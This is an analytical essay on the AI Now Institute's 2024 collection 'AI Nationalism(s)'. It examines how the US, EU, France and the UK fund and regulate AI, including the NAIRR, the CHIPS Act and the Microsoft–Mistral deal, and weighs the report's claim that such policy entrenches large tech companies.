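# "AI Nationalism(s)", the AI Now Institute's 2024 report on how governments promote AI

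## What the report is and what it argues

*AI Nationalism(s): Global Industrial Policy Approaches to AI*, published by the AI Now Institute in March 2024, is a collection of seven essays on how governments promote artificial intelligence (AI) and who benefits. Its editors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argue that states that spend public money and relax rules to lead in AI mostly strengthen the few companies, most of them American, that already dominate the field.

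Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. The institute has been independent since mid-2022 and is funded by foundations, with no money from corporate donors. Kak and Myers West run it together. It already had a position on this subject before the report, since one of its stated aims is to steer policy away from concentrating power in very few companies.

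Two of the essays are about the United States. Susannah Glickman gives a history of American technology policy since the Cold War, and Kak and Myers West examine the Biden administration's approach. Max von Thun writes on the European Union, Jyoti Panday and Mila T Samdub on India, Matt Davies on the United Kingdom, Sandra Makumbirofa on South Africa, and Islam Al Khatib on the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Kak's executive summary draws a general argument from the essays. China has no chapter and appears only as a rival that other countries say they must outcompete.

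### Where "AI nationalism" comes from

The phrase "AI nationalism" predates the collection. The British venture capitalist Ian Hogarth used it in a June 2018 blog post, *AI Nationalism*, for a new kind of geopolitics that he expected machine learning to bring about. He predicted that governments would come to see AI as decisive for economic and military strength, and would respond by backing national champions (companies whose success a state treats as its own), blocking foreign takeovers and competing for talent. He listed nine such policies roughly in order of how common they were, from research funding to nationalisation, and expected governments to make more use of the drastic ones. He distinguished predicting these policies from approving of them. In the long run he wanted AI to become a global public good, though he thought a defensive "AI patriotism" would serve smaller countries in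 the meantime.

Within a year the New Statesman (2019) credited him with the prediction. Before the report, AI Now published a guest essay on AI nationalism in which Kerry McInerney criticised the rhetoric of an arms race between China and the United States. By January 2024 the term had appeared in a headline in The Economist, *Machine of the state. Welcome to the era of AI nationalism* (2024). The article reported that Britain, France, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had promised about $40 billion for AI in 2023. The plural in the AI Now title reflects Kak's view that each government has its own story about why it needs AI.

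### What counts as industrial policy

In the executive summary of the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)*, Kak defines AI industrial policy as investment, regulation and government spending that aim to shape, and at present mostly to promote, a nation's strength in AI. To the familiar tools of subsidies and tax credits, she adds joint ventures between state and industry, the opening of government data to companies, and competition law, because a government that approves a merger also shapes an industry. The AI Now Institute defined the term more broadly when it announced the project, including export controls, intellectual property law and the stories that governments tell about AI leadership.

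Because the report's definition of industrial policy includes both action and inaction, almost any growth of a large technology company in any country can be described as a result of such policy. The definition works only if each essay identifies the particular decision behind the outcome it criticizes.

AI Nationalism(s) is broad for good reason, since much of what helps AI developers is not labelled "AI". It therefore covers the whole AI stack, which consists of compute (the chips, data centres and cloud services that developers need to train and run models), data, models and labour. A survey of national AI strategies alone would miss the US CHIPS Act, for example, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. AI was at first one of several industries listed as benefiting from the act. Then ChatGPT set off a surge in demand for advanced chips, and by spring 2023 AI had become a leading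 reason for making them in the US. Glickman thinks grand promises about AI have long been used to justify funding for duller improvements in chips.

### The argument, step by step

The report's argument starts from the principle, followed by developers of large general-purpose models, that bigger is better. On that principle, leadership takes enormous amounts of compute and data, and only a few companies own enough of both. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, the trade scholar Susan Ariel Aaronson (2024) cites a US Federal Trade Commission figure of about 20 firms with the infrastructure, capital and data to create large language models. A government that wants national leadership, and accepts that leadership means large models, therefore has to buy from such firms or partner with them. This gives more money and influence to the companies that were already ahead and increases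 their lead.

Kak applies the same reasoning to programmes for "democratizing" AI, which aim to give more people and institutions the means to develop it. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to compute and data, is an example because its pilot relies partly on resources that AI companies donate. More people can build models, but the companies still decide what kind of AI everyone builds. The editors at the AI Now Institute conclude that current industrial policy "functions only" to expand and concentrate private power.

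Hogarth had started from the opposite premise. In 2018 the leading firms were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute. He thought this was small next to a government's budget, and inferred that Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the United States and China. The disagreement matters because, if a determined state can pay for its own compute, it can choose to stop depending on others.

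The premise about scale could also be wrong, because a country might get what it needs from small models, or from open models on modest hardware, and so have less need for the incumbents. Kak partly concedes this when she criticizes governments for accepting scale as a proxy for progress without asking why.

The last step, from dependence to a growing lead, seems to me the weakest-supported one in the chain.

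A company can sell to a government and still fall behind its competitors, and the established companies might have grown just as fast without public money. In its project announcement, the AI Now Institute described "more noise than action" and relatively low levels of investment. Such small sums can hardly explain the dominance of the largest technology companies, though they may show where larger sums would go later.

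### Three ways policy can strengthen incumbents

The editors' conclusion covers several processes that need different evidence. In the simplest, public money reaches the incumbents because a state subsidises compute and the subsidy pays for Nvidia's chips or for time on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Kak connects this with the "derisking state" that the economist Daniela Gabor describes in *The (European) Derisking State*. Such a state pursues public goals by adjusting the risks and returns of private investment until investors come in. Gabor herself writes about infrastructure and green industry. A 2023 panel at Phenomenal World described the aim as getting private capital to own the assets that the state wants it to own.

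Governments can take on some of the risk of a private investment while the investors keep the profit. For example, if a government promises to rent half of a new data centre for ten years, the owner keeps the profit if demand is strong, but the public goes on paying the rent if demand collapses. The historical example in "AI Nationalism(s)" is the Small Business Innovation Research programme. On Glickman's account, the US government used it to reduce the risk to venture capitalists and also gave them a say in which firms received state funds. Kak's contemporary example is India's public data platforms.

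To show this process at work, a researcher would examine contracts to find how much of a compute budget went to incumbents, on what terms, and who bears the loss if demand fails. Showing that the state paid incumbents would not be enough, since nearly every large buyer of compute pays the same few suppliers. The state would have added to their market power only if its orders were large relative to their private business or shut out competitors.

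Local challengers can also become dependent on the companies they are supposed to challenge. Microsoft took a minority stake in Mistral, France's main AI champion, in February 2024. State support for a firm in that position may indirectly increase demand for an incumbent's cloud. Evidence of dependence would include shareholdings, cloud contracts, exclusivity clauses and the cost to the challenger of changing supplier. A firm that can move between competing clouds still depends on a concentrated sector, but that is milder than capture by a single company.

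Ministers who want a national champion may also press lawmakers to relax legislation that would burden it, which benefits foreign incumbents subject to the same legislation. Von Thun makes this charge about the EU's AI Act. Kak adds the spread of regulatory sandboxes, which let companies experiment for a limited time under lighter obligations. The evidence consists of successive drafts, lobbying records, and ministers citing competitiveness when a duty is dropped. This evidence can show why a rule was weakened, but it is harder to show who gained, because compliance costs often weigh most on small firms and a lighter rule may help a challenger more than it helps Google.

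### "Why AI?"

The editors open their introduction by asking why governments should promote AI at all. They consider what governments might give up to do so, asking whether a state should advance educational technology instead of providing more students with school lunches, or pay for AI medical software ahead of home healthcare. They also ask whether the gains from AI climate modelling justify the energy used to train the models. Kak finds that official documents seldom go beyond general promises of productivity and scientific progress, and rarely identify actual uses.

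"AI Nationalism(s)" does not estimate either side of these comparisons, but calls for governments to do so. An official could fairly reply that money saved on compute would probably go back to a science budget instead of funding school lunches, so the lunch comparison works better as a test of a government's reasons for spending on compute than as a spending proposal. A more serious obstacle is the claim that a rival will win the AI race unless the country speeds up. A government that accepts this claim will treat AI as a security expense and will not compare it with school lunches at all.

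Kak takes a standard for judging the spending from *Administering a Democratic Industrial Policy*, by the legal scholars Amy Kapczynski and Michaels (2024). They point out that industrial policy relies on grants, loans, government contracts and ownership stakes, which give officials a great deal of discretion and which scholars of administrative law have largely ignored. They propose attaching conditions to public money, using public ownership, and building "countervailing power", so that disorganised and marginalised groups can influence both the government and the firms it subsidises. Kapczynski's short account in Democracy Journal, *Industrial Policy as Democratic Practice*, mentions child care and a ban on share buybacks as conditions that a government might impose.

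Kapczynski and Michaels welcome industrial policy, provided that it is democratic. Kak takes from them the point that a state may also use it to shrink a harmful sector, such as cryptocurrency. However, the demand for public accountability does not follow from the worry about market power, and the two can conflict. Voters and unions with real influence over AI policy might well choose a national champion and the jobs they expect from it. Kak comes close to this difficulty when she discusses a proposal to redirect American innovation policy towards manufacturing. She objects that the proposal appeals mainly to white, male, working-class voters, and that Amazon's investments in supply chains would leave it well placed to profit.

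### What the method can establish

"AI Nationalism(s)" draws on policy documents, press reports and history. None of its contributors measures market shares before and after a policy, or compares a country that intervened with a similar one that did not. Their evidence can therefore show a way that public support reaches an incumbent, but not how much of the incumbent's strength came from that support. The word "only" makes the editors' conclusion stronger than this kind of evidence can support. Kak criticises the shifting metrics, such as patents and most-cited papers, that commentators use to score the US–China race, but the collection offers no better measure.

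There was little to measure in March 2024. The NAIRR pilot had begun in January, and Microsoft's investment in Mistral was a few weeks old. The essays are best read as predictions about policies that were just starting.

The missing chapter on China is a bigger problem, because China would have been the hardest test of the report's argument. Hogarth judged in 2018 that protectionism had worked there and had produced the only AI companies able to rival America's. Aaronson describes how Beijing disciplined its technology giants from 2020 but changed course by 2022 as growth slowed, after which some 17 city governments pledged vouchers for AI start-ups to rent time in state-run data centres. Chinese policy seems to have created large Chinese firms. That would support the claim that industrial policy favours large firms, but count against the claim that those firms are largely American. Kak calls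 it myopic to see the AI race as a contest between two powers, which is a good reason to study other countries but a poor reason to leave out China.

### Aaronson's rival complaint

Six months after the collection, Aaronson published her paper with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. She distinguishes policies that build up domestic AI from "AI nationalism", which she defines more narrowly as policies that hamper foreign production or trade, whether or not officials intend it. She looks at policies on data and computing infrastructure and asks whether each one discriminates against foreigners. Export controls on chips for China clearly do. Programmes such as the NAIRR or Europe's supercomputers for start-ups may distort trade if they exclude foreign users, but that is not their purpose.

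Aaronson argues that such policies backfire. Developing countries have to pay for AI services from the same states that subsidise them, and smaller allies grow uneasy. She quotes advisers to the Australian government on the risks of relying on a few, mainly American, companies, and a warning about "strategic dependencies" from a Dutch government paper. In a later version, *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (2025), she borrows the term "beggar-thy-neighbour" from the economist Joan Robinson, who used it in the 1930s for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. She suggests that American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital may fit the term.

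The two works largely agree about the incumbents. Aaronson finds that AI nationalist policies appear to help the countries with the largest and most established technology firms, and she fears that shielding those firms from foreign competition will make them lazy, though she acknowledges that research is mixed on whether protection helps or harms innovation. The two works disagree about the remedy. Aaronson wants governments to negotiate common rules for exchanging data, and worries about Washington's retreat from its explicit support for free data flows. Kak sees trade deals as one way governments lock in weak regulation, and considers the Biden administration's distance from the technology companies on trade a gain.

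Few responses to the collection itself have been published. Aaronson's 2024 bibliography lists neither Kak nor the institute, although it covers the same subject. The people the AI Now Institute thanks for comments on the introduction and framing include Kapczynski, whose standard the editors adopt, and Whittaker, who co-founded the institute. A free-trade advocate or an official running a subsidy programme would probably have been harder to convince.

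## The United States: public money for computing and the race with rivals

Until recently the US government paid for most American AI research. According to Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, the field consisted of a few small projects until 1962, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened an office for information processing and turned them into a large field. Private companies had little patience for research that might take decades to pay off, so federal money kept work on speech recognition and language processing going when industry lost interest. Glickman uses this history to argue that the 2022 CHIPS Act continued an older American policy, in which officials moved risk from investors to the state and won funding by pointing to a foreign rival.

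### Venture capital and the fear of Japan

Defence spending fell as the Vietnam War wound down, and by 1975 Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science was at its lowest in two decades. Unemployed defence engineers wanted civilian work and venture capitalists wanted subsidies. The two groups came together at a White House conference on small business in January 1980, where their top request to legislators was the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). President Carter cut the programme's funding, but President Reagan backed it despite opposition from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the large electronics companies.

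The government funds and oversees the first two of the programme's three phases, in which a small company develops its technology and officials evaluate it. Venture capitalists invest in the third, when many of the companies likely to fail have already done so at public expense and the wait for a return is shorter. Glickman quotes the political scientist Linda Weiss, who found that federal programmes supply most of the high-risk early capital for American innovation. In return, federal agencies gained seats on the boards of new companies and some influence over their technology.

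This is good evidence that the public took risks and private companies profited, but weaker evidence that industrial policy favours incumbents. SBIR gave money to small electronics companies, and large ones opposed it. The government could presumably finance challengers again. Kak would answer that scale makes this harder, because a start-up that trains a large model usually has to rent compute from a company it hopes to displace.

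In the early 1980s the rival was Japan, whose government had announced the Fifth Generation Computer System, a programme for AI and logic programming. Many in Congress found it more urgent than any communist threat. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, visited Japan with colleagues, and they came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind in computers and AI and were heading down the wrong path. But Cooper later confessed that they had "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had done so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative, and Reagan signed the law on 8 December 1983.

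Glickman includes the confession only in a footnote, citing *Strategic Computing*, a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. It deserves a place in the main text because it is probably the best single piece of evidence in the collection for distrusting talk of a race.

Japanese competition in chips, however, was real. Orders to American semiconductor companies dropped suddenly in December 1984, and the industry recovered partly by copying Japanese methods, with about half a billion dollars of federal money for SEMATECH, a research consortium. Officials had exaggerated Japan's lead in AI at roughly the same time, so a claim about a rival that is false for one technology may be true for a related one.

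### Biden's promise and the NAIRR

In an April 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described an industrial strategy that would attract private investment without "picking winners and losers". In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, Kak and West interpret the speech as an attempt to separate the national interest from that of the largest American companies. They argue that this separation did not extend to AI. The administration's green programmes had a clear objective in tackling climate change, but officials never explained what public good the AI money was meant to achieve, and their plans for public computing still relied on the large cloud companies.

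Kak and West's main example is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In January 2023 a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Kak and West say $2.25 billion of this would go to commercial cloud companies on six-year contracts, with a cap of $200 million per provider and at least six providers in each round. They call the plan a subsidy to an already concentrated market. They also doubt the NAIRR could compete with industry, since Amazon had pledged $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone.

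Kak and West give the correct sums but misdescribe the recipients. In the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the $2.25 billion is for "resource providers", which include universities and federally funded laboratories as well as companies, and which supply data, software and training as well as compute. The $200 million cap is based on a provider spending $90 million on acquiring equipment and $110 million on running it, which fits a university supercomputer better than a cloud contract. Awards could last up to six years. The Task Force also wanted to include commercial clouds, at discounted rates. Its members included a vice-president of Google Cloud and the director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputing centre.

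The Amazon and Task Force figures also cover different periods. Amazon planned to spend its $35 billion by 2040, while the Task Force's budget covered six years.

| Spending | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All NAIRR resource providers, as proposed | $2.25 billion over six years | $375 million |
| One NAIRR provider at the cap | $200 million over six years | about $33 million |
| Amazon's Virginia data centres | $35 billion, 2023 to 2040 | about $2 billion |
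| Federal AI-related contracts in 2022 | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |

Amazon's total is almost sixteen times what the Task Force proposed for providers, but its yearly spending is only about five times the proposed yearly amount. Kak and West's point about scale still holds, because Amazon's figures cover one company in one state. The last row, an estimate they cite elsewhere in the essay, matters more for their argument. Ordinary federal purchasing of AI in 2022 was nearly nine times the yearly sum proposed for NAIRR providers. Those contracts are probably the first place to look for public money that strengthens incumbents.

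### Can a small programme entrench large companies?

Kak and West think the NAIRR is too small to rival the incumbents and yet will entrench them. Both claims could be true, but the entrenchment could not come from revenue, because even an award at the cap, $33 million a year, would make no visible difference to Amazon's position. It would have to come from researchers' dependence on the companies or from the companies' influence over what researchers study.

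Researchers could easily become dependent on one company's cloud by storing data on it and writing code around its tools, which would make it expensive to leave. CloudBank, an earlier portal that Kak and West regard as the template, offers the clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Students who learn on these services may keep using them at work. But Kak and West give no figures on how often researchers switch providers or what switching costs them.

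*AI Nationalism(s)* has better evidence about the research agenda. The NAIRR pilot combines government supercomputers with a marketplace of resources from companies and other organisations. Several companies can restrict their offers to particular types of institution or work. A company could, for example, give credits for drug discovery but not for audits of its own models. The programme's scale also limits research. The Task Force's first target was enough compute for 50,000 researchers to have 1,000 hours each on machines with four graphics processors. The same compute could instead serve 25,000 researchers and let up to 40 teams a year tackle a problem on the scale of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. That is plenty for studying small models but far too little for reproducing the largest commercial ones.

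Without the NAIRR, many academics would go without compute or leave to work for the companies. The Task Force cited this brain drain as a reason to act, and listed auditing, bias and safety among the research it hoped to support. A scientist with donated cloud time can still publish something the donor dislikes, so the NAIRR probably weakens the companies' hold on research a little compared with doing nothing. Kak and West's complaint is much stronger when the NAIRR is compared with a programme that uses publicly owned computers.

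John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, helped draft the original proposal and opposed that alternative. He told the journal Science in 2021 that a public supercomputer centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years, while cloud providers were the ones innovating and spending what it took to stay up to date. The Task Force's partial answer was to add new providers every two years and keep each for six, so that some of the equipment would always be recent. Etchemendy's objection is serious for anyone who wants to train frontier models, but it matters less to a biologist who needs many hours on ordinary machines.

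In January 2024 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced Empire AI, a consortium of universities with its own computing centre in the north of the state. The state committed $275 million, and the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, added $125 million. The total is twice the largest award the Task Force would have allowed. Owning the centre means researchers don't need a cloud contract, although the consortium must still buy its chips in a market that Nvidia dominates. Kak and West fairly classify such state projects as public compute "without scale", but a centre too small to compete with Amazon can still let its researchers choose their own questions.

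### The CHIPS Act and the Arizona factories

Congress and the Commerce Department attached conditions to the CHIPS Act's subsidies. Builders must pay prevailing wages, and companies must guarantee childcare for workers. Kapczynski and Michaels recommend such conditions. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, objected to the labour rules, but the government kept them. In the NAIRR pilot, a public programme, companies instead set conditions on what they contributed.

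The AI Now Institute's executive summary wrongly attributes TSMC's expansion in Arizona to the demand for chips that ChatGPT set off in spring 2023, and Kak and West likewise present TSMC as responding to that demand. Kak and West's own footnotes rule this out, because TSMC had already announced its decisions by then. For the plan to make more advanced chips in Arizona, they cite a TSMC press release of 6 December 2022, only six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the additional $3.5 billion, they cite a news article of 14 February 2023. Excitement about AI may have made the factories more important to politicians afterwards.

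Kak and West's argument about the limits of the subsidy is better supported. They cite 2023 reporting that chips from the Arizona plant would go back to Taiwan for packaging, the last step before anyone can use them. If so, the factory would move one stage of production to America but leave the supply chain dependent on Taiwan.

### The race framing and its critics

Members of Congress later used Cooper's tactic when they introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. Their fact sheet warned that Britain and China were building public supercomputers. Kak and West observe that a programme that grew out of talk about democratizing AI was becoming part of an arms race. The tactic continued after Biden left office. When Babin's committee took up the same bill in June 2026, his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* cited the Chinese Communist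 Party's heavy investment in AI.

The AI Now Institute objects to the race framing for several reasons besides its use in raising money. The institute says that companies and officials also use the race to resist regulation and dismiss calls for slower development. The framing makes commercial and security goals hard to tell apart, because if the first country to build human-level AI wins, the companies trying to build it become security assets for the state to protect. Describing AI as a contest between two powers also leaves out everyone else, including governments such as the UAE's that deal with both.

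The race may be real even if people use it in the ways these objections describe, and an argument that is convenient for Nvidia can still be correct. Clancy and Naugle (2026) argue in *AI Sovereignty* that the race should be taken seriously. They expect AI to become an instrument of national power, and countries that cannot build their own to be at a strategic disadvantage. They compare AI to combat aircraft. A country may buy excellent planes from abroad, but it then depends on a foreign supplier, and a large fleet that is several generations old will lose to a smaller modern one. Factories, power supplies and skilled workers also take years to build up, so a government that waits until it feels the shortage will have to wait years more.

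But Clancy and Naugle assume the rivalry at the outset. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects without estimated quantities, and they acknowledge that their starting assumptions are open to debate. The model also supports one of the critics' worries. If governments judge their AI by how it compares with an adversary's, an arms race may follow, and each side gains a reason to damage the other's supplies of chips, electricity and water. They cite Iran's use of drones against data centres as an example. So even someone who thinks the rivalry is real has reason to be careful about making it the goal of policy.

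The lack of a chapter on China weakens the collection most here. Cooper's confession is convincing because he had gone to Japan and knew that the threat was weak. Without similar work on Chinese laboratories, chips and subsidies, the institute can show who profits from fear of China, but it cannot show whether the fear is exaggerated or whether stricter American rules would have let Chinese companies catch up.

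Chinese companies supplied some of the missing evidence. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems of the time. R1 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have since released strong open-weight models. These releases make it hard to dismiss Chinese competition as a lobbyist's invention. DeepSeek also weakened the premise that leadership requires the most compute, because it trained its models on fewer and less capable chips than its American rivals could buy. Governments and universities can now download good models, though they still need chips to run them.

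### What Washington has done since

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, called for faster data-centre permits and for exports of American AI to allies. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send funding. A month earlier, the AI Now Institute had published *Artificial Power*, which argued that the AI race, already an excuse for deregulation, had also become a reason for direct state support of the industry. The Action Plan fits that description well. *Artificial Power* also put more weight than the 2024 collection on organising by workers and communities, and less on persuading officials to design better programmes.

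The NAIRR has survived on a much smaller budget. By the time the National Science Foundation invited bids to run a permanent version, the pilot had served more than 400 research teams with help from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. The partners included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). In September 2026, the foundation gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the operations centre (Bruch, 2026). The Task Force had wanted about $60 million a year for the same kind of work, and the award provides $7 million. It cannot pay for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so the centre has to coordinate computers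 that agencies already own and whatever companies choose to offer. Kak and West's fear of a large subsidy to the cloud companies has not come true. Their worry about dependence looks better founded than it did in 2024, because a programme that cannot buy computers has little leverage over the companies that lend them.

Congress may still provide more. The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. That month Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a draft of another bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the draft would write the NAIRR into law and override many state AI laws. It also includes provisions on the safety of the most advanced models and on monitoring AI's effects on workers. A university that wants computing time would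 thus have a reason to support a bill that removes state regulation. Kak and West had criticised the NAIRR for not reducing the companies' power, and this draft could go further by also limiting the states' power to regulate those companies.

The federal stake in Intel fits the collection's argument less well. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it from CHIPS Act grants that it had promised but not yet paid. The government was openly supporting a national champion, but Intel had fallen far behind Nvidia and TSMC and was not an AI incumbent. The deal also departs from Gabor's derisking state, because taxpayers gain if the shares rise. However, they have little say in the company, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

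In September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government was treating a few large companies as partners in national policy, much as the AI Now Institute had warned. But it was also asking them for commitments, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make these binding. If it does, the effect on competition will depend on whether smaller companies must pay for the same audits.

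Sullivan's distance between the national interest and the companies' interests has largely gone. In February 2026 American officials went to a summit in India to reject global governance of AI and to promote exports of what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "sovereign AI technologies". Later in the year the administration nevertheless got all the G20 members, including China, to agree to the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that favours light regulation and no new regulatory agencies. The United States and China have so far agreed only on loose rules, but they can evidently agree on how to regulate AI, which weakens the claim that each must loosen its rules for fear of the other.

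## The European Union and the United Kingdom: the search for national champions

The companies that dominate AI are mostly foreign to Europe, so a European government that wants a champion has to build one up, usually while buying from the firms it hopes to challenge. Max von Thun, who has co-written a report on AI monopolies for the Open Markets Institute, describes the EU's attempts in *To Innovate or to Regulate?*, his essay for the AI Now Institute. Matt Davies covers Britain in *A Lost Decade?*

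### Europe's return to industrial policy

Until the early 2000s, European governments largely agreed to leave industry alone. According to von Thun, the financial crash of 2007–08 and the long slump after it made them more willing to intervene. China's rise and an unpredictable United States then made them worry about depending on others, and the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine exposed how much Europe relied on foreign suppliers for medical equipment and chips. They were also frustrated that only one European company, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, ranked among the world's twenty largest technology firms.

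The EU borrowed on capital markets to create a €723 billion recovery fund and required member states to plan at least a fifth of their spending for digital projects. It also loosened its limits on state aid three times. Those limits exist to stop rich countries from outbidding poor ones. France and Germany accounted for nearly four-fifths of the aid the European Commission approved, and small countries may benefit little from subsidized French or German champions. Eleven member states urged caution in February 2023.

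The Commission's 2015 digital strategy did not mention AI. By January 2024 the Commission was offering start-ups time on public supercomputers and had put together a package of nearly €3 billion for computing, start-up support and the use of AI in industry. Von Thun thinks this could help European alternatives to the large American companies, but he notes that the Commission unreservedly endorsed the same data-intensive models those companies favour.

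One European scheme is hard to reconcile with the editors' claim that industrial policy only strengthens private, largely American power. In December 2023 the Commission let seven countries spend up to €1.2 billion on cloud projects by nineteen companies. Only European companies could take part, so none of the aid went directly to Amazon or Microsoft. Some of the recipients were large, including Deutsche Telekom, Siemens and SAP, and von Thun worries about subsidies to big European firms too.

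### France and its unicorns

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's first AI strategy in 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money for research institutes, start-ups, open data and recruitment. He warned that the country could lose its sovereignty if it "missed the start of the war". In 2021 his government added €1.5 billion and set targets for training students and for France's share of the world AI market. In 2023 it added more than €1 billion for research clusters, open-source AI and state supercomputers, and tried to steer €7 billion from private institutions into the field. Altogether France promised a little over €4 billion of public money in five years. Germany, by comparison, planned to spend nearly €500 million on AI research in 2024 alone.

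French officials justified the spending partly by attacking foreign monopolies. The ambassador for digital affairs defended support for open-source AI as a way to avoid a world where two, three or four companies "negotiate the rights to innovate". Macron meanwhile wanted French champions and at least 100 "unicorns", companies worth €1 billion or more. Von Thun gives 2023 as the deadline for the unicorns, but the deadline in the June 2022 Reuters headline he cites is 2030.

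A government can oppose a foreign monopoly and support a local challenger without contradicting itself, though von Thun finds the combination somewhat paradoxical. The problem arises when the government asks for special treatment for the challenger, as France did over the AI Act.

### The AI Act and Microsoft's €15 million

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts uses by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on others, such as credit scoring. The Commission drafted it before ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 the European Parliament pushed to add duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build many products on. Siemens, Airbus, Renault and other companies warned in June that the law would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Lobby groups for the large technology companies made a similar argument in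 September.

In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of strict legal duties. They argued that the law should focus on applications because the risks lay there. Journalists reported heavy lobbying of the French and German governments by Mistral, a Paris company founded that year, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart. Mistral's adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had invested in the company, drew particular criticism. While in office, he had called it "nonsense" to put regulation before innovation.

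The three governments lost, and the December 2023 agreement kept the duties, with the heaviest for the most powerful models and lighter transparency rules for the rest. Macron said that Europe would have to re-evaluate the rules if they drove away its AI pioneers. On 26 February 2024 Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership, and Kak wrote soon afterwards that the partnership had contradicted the governments' arguments.

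Kak also wrote that Microsoft had "acquired a minority stake", which overstates what it bought. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the terms. Microsoft paid €15 million for convertible bonds, which would turn into shares at a later funding round. In May 2024 it owned no shares, and at Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion the bonds would have given it less than 1 percent of the company. Other investors, including Nvidia, bought bonds in the same €120 million issue. Mistral also promised to rent computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to offer its main commercial models there.

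British merger law applies only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's commercial policy. The CMA looked for such influence in Microsoft's deal with Mistral. Microsoft had no board seat or veto. Azure would supply a fairly modest part of the computing that Mistral had under contract, and Mistral remained free to sell its models through Amazon and others. The CMA concluded on 17 May 2024 that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the deal was good for competition.

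So the episode proves less than Kak suggests. A company can sincerely believe that strict rules would hurt it and still want a large distributor. A holding of under 1 percent does not show that Mistral had given up its independence. The three governments failed to win the exemption they wanted, so the episode cannot show that the wish for champions weakened the final law. It does show that they were willing to exempt OpenAI and Google as well in order to help Mistral. That is the most damaging part of the story, and it would be just as damaging without Microsoft's investment.

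### Competition law as industrial policy

Von Thun argues that regulation need not come at the expense of innovation. Safety rules can give people enough confidence to use AI, and strict enforcement of competition law can leave room for European companies to grow. He also supports subsidies, public purchasing and investment in infrastructure and education, provided that they help make the market more open and decentralised. He would like the EU itself to provide more of the money, because national subsidies, such as Germany's €10 billion for an Intel chip factory, set member states against each other.

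He mainly proposed using the Digital Markets Act, which lets the Commission forbid unfair practices by dominant "gatekeeper" companies. When he wrote, the act's list of covered services left out foundation models, and the Commission's first designations had left out the dominant companies' cloud services. He wanted both covered. He also wanted regulators to stop large companies from using partnerships and acquisitions to take over the field.

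Partnerships have proved hard to stop with merger law. Microsoft's ties to OpenAI were far deeper than its ties to Mistral, yet the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) ended in March 2025, fifteen months after it opened, with the finding that the deal, as with Mistral, did not qualify for investigation. Fortune (2024) had already reported that EU regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. This supports von Thun's complaint that enforcement lags behind the industry. It also suggests that his remedy needs rules like the Digital Markets Act's, which apply to a company's conduct whether or not it has bought another company.

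Von Thun expects more from open markets than Kak and West do. He thinks a Europe with several independent AI companies would already be an improvement, because customers could switch and no single firm could dictate terms. Kak and West doubt that adding developers changes much, because it might only mean more companies building the same thing.

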